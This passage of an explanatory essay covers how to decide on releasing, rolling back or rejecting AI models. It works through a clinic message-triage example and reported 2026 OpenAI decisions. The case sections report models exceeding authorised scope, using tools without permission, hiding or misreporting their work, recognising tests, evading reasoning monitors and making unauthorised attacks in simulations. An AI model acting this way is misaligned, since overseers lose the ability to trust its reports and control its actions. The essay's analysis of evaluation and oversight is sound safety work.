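The pattern is more credible because the clinic named these groups before the release. The clinic should roll back instead if the failures have no clear pattern. It should also roll back if its detector let the five noisy messages through, because the same detector could not keep similar messages away from the candidate.

### What evidence permits a second release

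A repaired model is a new candidate, and the team needs to show that the repair works and hasn't caused new faults. OpenAI turned the failures of its long-running model into new evaluations, trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. The company then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious breach of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

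That evidence supports a return to limited use, but not much more. OpenAI published no counts, and it notes that the model doesn't always repeat the same behaviour in a replay. A team can allow for this by replaying each case many times with both the old and new versions. If the old version repeats a fault in only 30% of replays, one clean replay of the new version is weak evidence of a fix, because the old version would also produce one 70% of the time. The old version would produce ten clean replays in a row only about 3% of the time.

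Replays test only the faults the team already knows about, so the clinic should also repeat its full offline test on fresh messages and confirm that the alarm that failed to go off the first time now works. The repaired candidate then starts again at 1%, and its sequential test restarts from zero.

The clinic should also limit how many repaired versions it will try. Each bad version has about a 5% chance of passing the sequential test, so if the clinic tried five bad versions, there would be about a 23% chance that at least one would pass.

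## Rejecting a model

A repaired version of the clinic's candidate starts again at 1% of messages, but some versions should be rejected before they reach that stage. Rejection applies only to one version, so the team may build and submit another.

### Grounds for rejection

A team needs evidence that a version is bad before rejecting it. The clearest evidence is a failure rate whose whole interval lies above the limit. The clinic rejects a version if this happens in both groups, or in one group that software can't separate from the other. One confirmed critical failure, such as showing a message to the wrong patient, is also enough to reject a version.

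A serious weakness that no fallback control can catch also justifies rejection. The clinic can check for one by calculating how many messages the system would miss if the fallback worked as well as it possibly could. The version that missed 60 of 300 noisy urgent messages did so mostly because it treated half-missing scans as complete. Suppose 45 of the 60 were such scans, and the clinic's detector flags none of them because the top half of the page looks normal. Even if staff and the candidate made no other mistakes, the system would miss 45 of 300 messages, or 15%, with an interval of 11.4% to 19.5%. More staff wouldn't help, since those scans never reach them. If the detector flagged 35 of the 45, only ten certain misses would remain, and the clinic should test the whole system before deciding.

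Missing evidence justifies holding a model, but not rejecting it. The clinic's original candidate missed 30 of 300 noisy messages, and the test was too small to decide whether it passed. If the clinic had rejected it, the developers would have had no known fault to fix, and the next version would probably have been undecided too on a test of that size.

Teams can also make the opposite mistake and keep a bad version on hold to avoid an argument. The version stays available, and somebody may release it under deadline pressure without any new evidence. Each hold should have an end date and a list of the missing evidence. If the team can never get that evidence, for example because a supplier refuses to allow tests, it should close the case and record that nobody has shown the version to be safe.

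### The rejection record

A rejection record lets other people check the decision and gives the developers something to fix. For the version above, it might look like this:

| Entry | At the clinic |
|---|---|
| Version | The candidate's version number, settings and instructions |
| Criteria | 8% limit and one-point margin, with the date the clinic set them |
| Test | 1,000 clean and 300 noisy urgent messages, with the dates they arrived |
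| Results | Clean: 40 missed. Noisy: 60 missed (15.9% to 24.9%). The incumbent missed 60 and 21 |
| Grounds | Noisy group clearly over the limit; the detector flags none of the 45 incomplete scans |
| Cause | Treats a scan with the lower half missing as complete |
| Needed for another attempt | A change aimed at that cause, and a test on new messages |
| Attempt | First of three |
| Decision | Who made it, when, and who disagreed |
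| Remaining access | Developers only; one month in shadow mode on a sample of messages |

The record should include disagreement because a minority may turn out to be right, as OpenAI's expert testers were about the GPT-4o update. It should also cover access because a company can keep using a model it has refused to sell. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets Californian and EU law, applies to models OpenAI has released but only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

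### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model, planned for October, would have replaced GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within the scope a person had authorised, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model hid what it had or hadn't done during tasks and used outside tools and services without asking permission.

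Gangwar also reports that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. That improvement makes both faults more dangerous, because people check less often on a model that can work alone, and they take longer to notice problems if its reports are false.

CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) suggests that OpenAI delayed the release, while Jackson's *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) describes a cancellation. Jackson reports that OpenAI will keep using the same base model to build later versions of GPT-6 while it works on the faults. That fits rejecting one version better than holding it, since OpenAI planned to change the model and not just test it further.

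These reports don't give failure rates, the number of test cases or a numerical threshold. OpenAI published an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) for a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, but apparently no such document for GPT-6.1 Astra.

The missing numbers matter because the incumbent had set an unusually high standard. In one test, GPT-6 Astra exceeded its authorised target in 0% of cases when a task was difficult or impossible, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in live use, did so in 48%. OpenAI hasn't said whether GPT-6.1 failed this test or a different one. Against a score of zero, a single failure makes a candidate look worse. If each model had 100 attempts, one failure against none could easily be chance, but ten would be strong evidence that the candidate is worse.

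A score of zero on one test also doesn't make the incumbent safe. On the day OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations, at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson quotes examples from the institute's report, including fake accounts that argued against accurate security reviews. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had labelled as real.

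### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after it rejected GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks at lower cost. The safety results were more mixed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, goes through the highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which include these changes:

| What OpenAI tested | Change from GPT-6 Astra |
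|---|---|
| Most tests of alignment, meaning whether the model acts as its developers intend | Similar results |
| Reporting known obstacles in its work | Worse; more likely to leave them out |
| Awareness of being in a test | More signs of it |
| Evading monitors that read its written reasoning | Better at evading them in some tests |
| Resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's rules | Worse in testing; OpenAI then adjusted which requests the model refuses |

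The highlights give the direction of these changes but not their size. The New Stack, a technology news site, reported that in OpenAI's tests the model concealed failures in coding work twice as often. Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, points out that the headline doesn't state what the model is being compared with. A doubling could also mean a rise from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%, which would call for very different decisions.

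GPT-6.2 therefore got worse in a way that resembles one of the two faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. The two decisions may still be consistent, because GPT-6.1 also did worse at staying within its authorised scope, and GPT-6.2 may have omitted less than GPT-6.1 did. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet, so this was a release with controls. But some of those controls depend on monitoring, and GPT-6.2 is better at evading one kind of monitor. Mowshowitz thinks that monitors with access to both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage, but he expects monitoring of the reasoning to lose its value soon.

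Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 missed. They would need a numerical threshold and results for both models on the same test. OpenAI's public explanation of the September decision included no threshold, and the highlights compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra rather than with the rejected GPT-6.1.

Changes to the tests make comparison harder still. The change log for the GPT-6 Astra card (OpenAI, 2026) shows that the company updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, six days before it withheld GPT-6.1. It also published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, which is the right way to change a test, because the incumbent's old scores no longer provide a fair comparison. The original GPT-6 Astra card has a section called "Coding Deception". *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), published in October, has a section called "Blocker Deception" in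 its place, and the GPT-6.2 card also has a section with that name. Anyone comparing scores across the cards first has to find out whether only the name changed.

Similar scores may also hide a decline if the newer model recognises more of the tests. Suppose a model never misbehaves in a test that it recognises, and misbehaves in 10% of all other cases. If it recognises half of the tests, its measured rate is 5%. If a later version recognises 80% of them, the rate falls to 2%, although its behaviour in real use hasn't improved. For this reason, Mowshowitz argues that similar scores on alignment tests mean OpenAI is losing ground.

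*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, makes a related argument about GPT-6 Astra. In one of its main tests, OpenAI hid a second answer in the software around some very hard hacking problems and checked whether the model would exploit it. The post says that faked good behaviour can't be ruled out, and argues that a badly aligned model could pass many of the published tests even without faking. This makes a pass weaker evidence of safety, though it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.2 is unsafe.

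### Passing by repetition

Because OpenAI planned to reuse GPT-6.1's base model, GPT-6.2 may be a repaired version of the model it rejected. There is nothing wrong with submitting a repaired model, but a team that keeps trying can also get a bad one through by luck. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing each test, and the team makes ten independent attempts, then:

**chance of at least one false pass = 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%**

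A version exactly at the limit would wrongly pass the clinic's three-way rule about 2.5% of the time. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one false pass would rise to 22%.

These figures assume new test cases each time. Reusing the old cases removes the chance of drawing an easier set on a later attempt, but it is usually worse because the developers can adjust the model until it handles those particular messages. A pass then no longer shows how the model would handle others. The clinic should test each version on messages that the developers haven't seen. Collecting a fresh set of 300 noisy urgent messages takes 15 days, which also stops the team from submitting a new version every day.

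The clinic can also limit the number of attempts and make each one stricter to account for the others. With three attempts, it would divide the permitted 2.5% by three. A version could then miss at most 59 of 1,000 clean urgent messages, instead of 63. A good candidate would miss about 40, so the stricter limit would hardly affect it.

The team should also have to state what caused the failure and what it changed, because a pass is much stronger evidence that a version is good when there was already good reason to expect it. Suppose the test passes 80% of good versions and 5% of bad ones. If the developers are guessing and only one version in ten is good, then out of 100 submissions, eight good versions and 4.5 bad ones pass on average, so more than a third of the versions that pass are bad. If the developers understand the fault well enough to make half of their versions good, the same test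 passes 40 good versions and 2.5 bad ones, and only 6% of the versions that pass are bad.

An outsider assessing GPT-6.2 would therefore want to know how many versions OpenAI tested after September, whether the test cases were new, and what change was supposed to make the model more honest about its work.

### The cost of a wrongful rejection

If a team rejects a good model, a worse one stays in use. Nobody complains, because the patients whose messages the worse model misses don't know that a better one existed.

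Suppose an unlucky test leads the clinic to reject the system with its fallback control, which would have missed 2.2 fewer urgent messages a day than the incumbent. If the next version takes 90 days, the mistake causes about 198 avoidable misses. A bad system on full release would miss 5.8 more a day than the incumbent. If the clinic noticed and reversed the release within a week, that mistake would cause about 41. The break-even calculation for rollback works here too. Rejection does less expected harm than release only when the chance that the system is bad exceeds:

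**198 ÷ (198 + 41) ≈ 83%**

If the clinic took 90 days to notice, the bad release would cause 522 extra misses, and the threshold would fall to 28%. A team that detects failures quickly can therefore reject less often.

The clinic has more than two options, so this need not conflict with the rule that wider exposure needs evidence of safety. A week at 10% of traffic would cause about four extra misses if the system were bad, and a 15-day hold would cause 33 if it were good. Either large mistake would cause far more, so an uncertain candidate should normally get a hold or a limited release. The calculation leaves out critical failures, such as a message reaching the wrong patient, which the clinic can't make up for by sorting other messages better.

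Some rejections do patients no harm. The version that missed 60 of 300 noisy messages would miss 7.2 urgent messages a day, one more than the incumbent. As far as is known, rejecting GPT-6.1 did not reduce safety either, because OpenAI found it worse than the incumbent on the faults that mattered. Users did miss out on a more capable model, and Jackson reports that some promised to switch to Anthropic.

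The clinic can check whether its criteria are too strict by leaving a rejected version in shadow mode for a month, as its record allows. If nurses' labels show that the version would have beaten the incumbent in both groups without a critical failure, the clinic should reconsider the criteria before the next test.

### Who should decide

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs, the company's leaders approve or reject those recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. Other developers have comparable policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists their shared features, which include conditions for halting development and plans for internal and external oversight.

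The case for leaving the decision with the company is that it knows the most about the model and can act fastest. Companies also sometimes reject their own models, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 the day before its DevDay conference, where it might have announced the model.

A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, could make such decisions easier to check. The clinic's safety case would link the claim that the system misses at most 8% of noisy urgent messages to the offline test, the detector's results and the assumption that a nurse is always on duty. Writing the argument out also helps other people find its weak points. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers could use safety cases to make release decisions and regulators could use them to check compliance. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026)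 applies methods from older safety-critical industries and works through an example that includes a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

OpenAI has begun to adopt the idea. On the day it withheld GPT-6.1, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the results it produces. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is difficult to predict. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

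Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to withhold GPT-6.1 but argues that no private company should have the power to make that decision, because having the best model on the market brings in money and a competitor can profit from any delay. Jackson also doubts OpenAI in particular, because its agents accessed Australian government medical data and the company apparently didn't tell officials for weeks. Jackson wants governments to be able to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

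Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. The worry is reasonable, because a large company can afford compliance work that might keep a smaller rival out of the market.

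OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Evaluating a model does not by itself give them the power to stop its release. OpenAI has also proposed that all leading developers agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. A common rule would reduce the disadvantage of being the only company to wait. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open the exact threshold and how a developer would pass the first check.

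It is probably best to require approval from both the company and an outside body, so that either can stop a release. If each would wrongly pass 5% of bad models, and their mistakes were independent, only 0.25% of bad models would get past both. Requiring both approvals would also lead to more wrongful rejections. If each wrongly refused 10% of good models, again independently, together they would refuse 19%.

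An outside body that only reads the company's test results will mostly repeat the company's mistakes, so to be independent it needs its own test cases and access to the model. The clinic can do the same on a small scale by giving a doctor outside the project a separate set of labelled messages and the power to stop the release.
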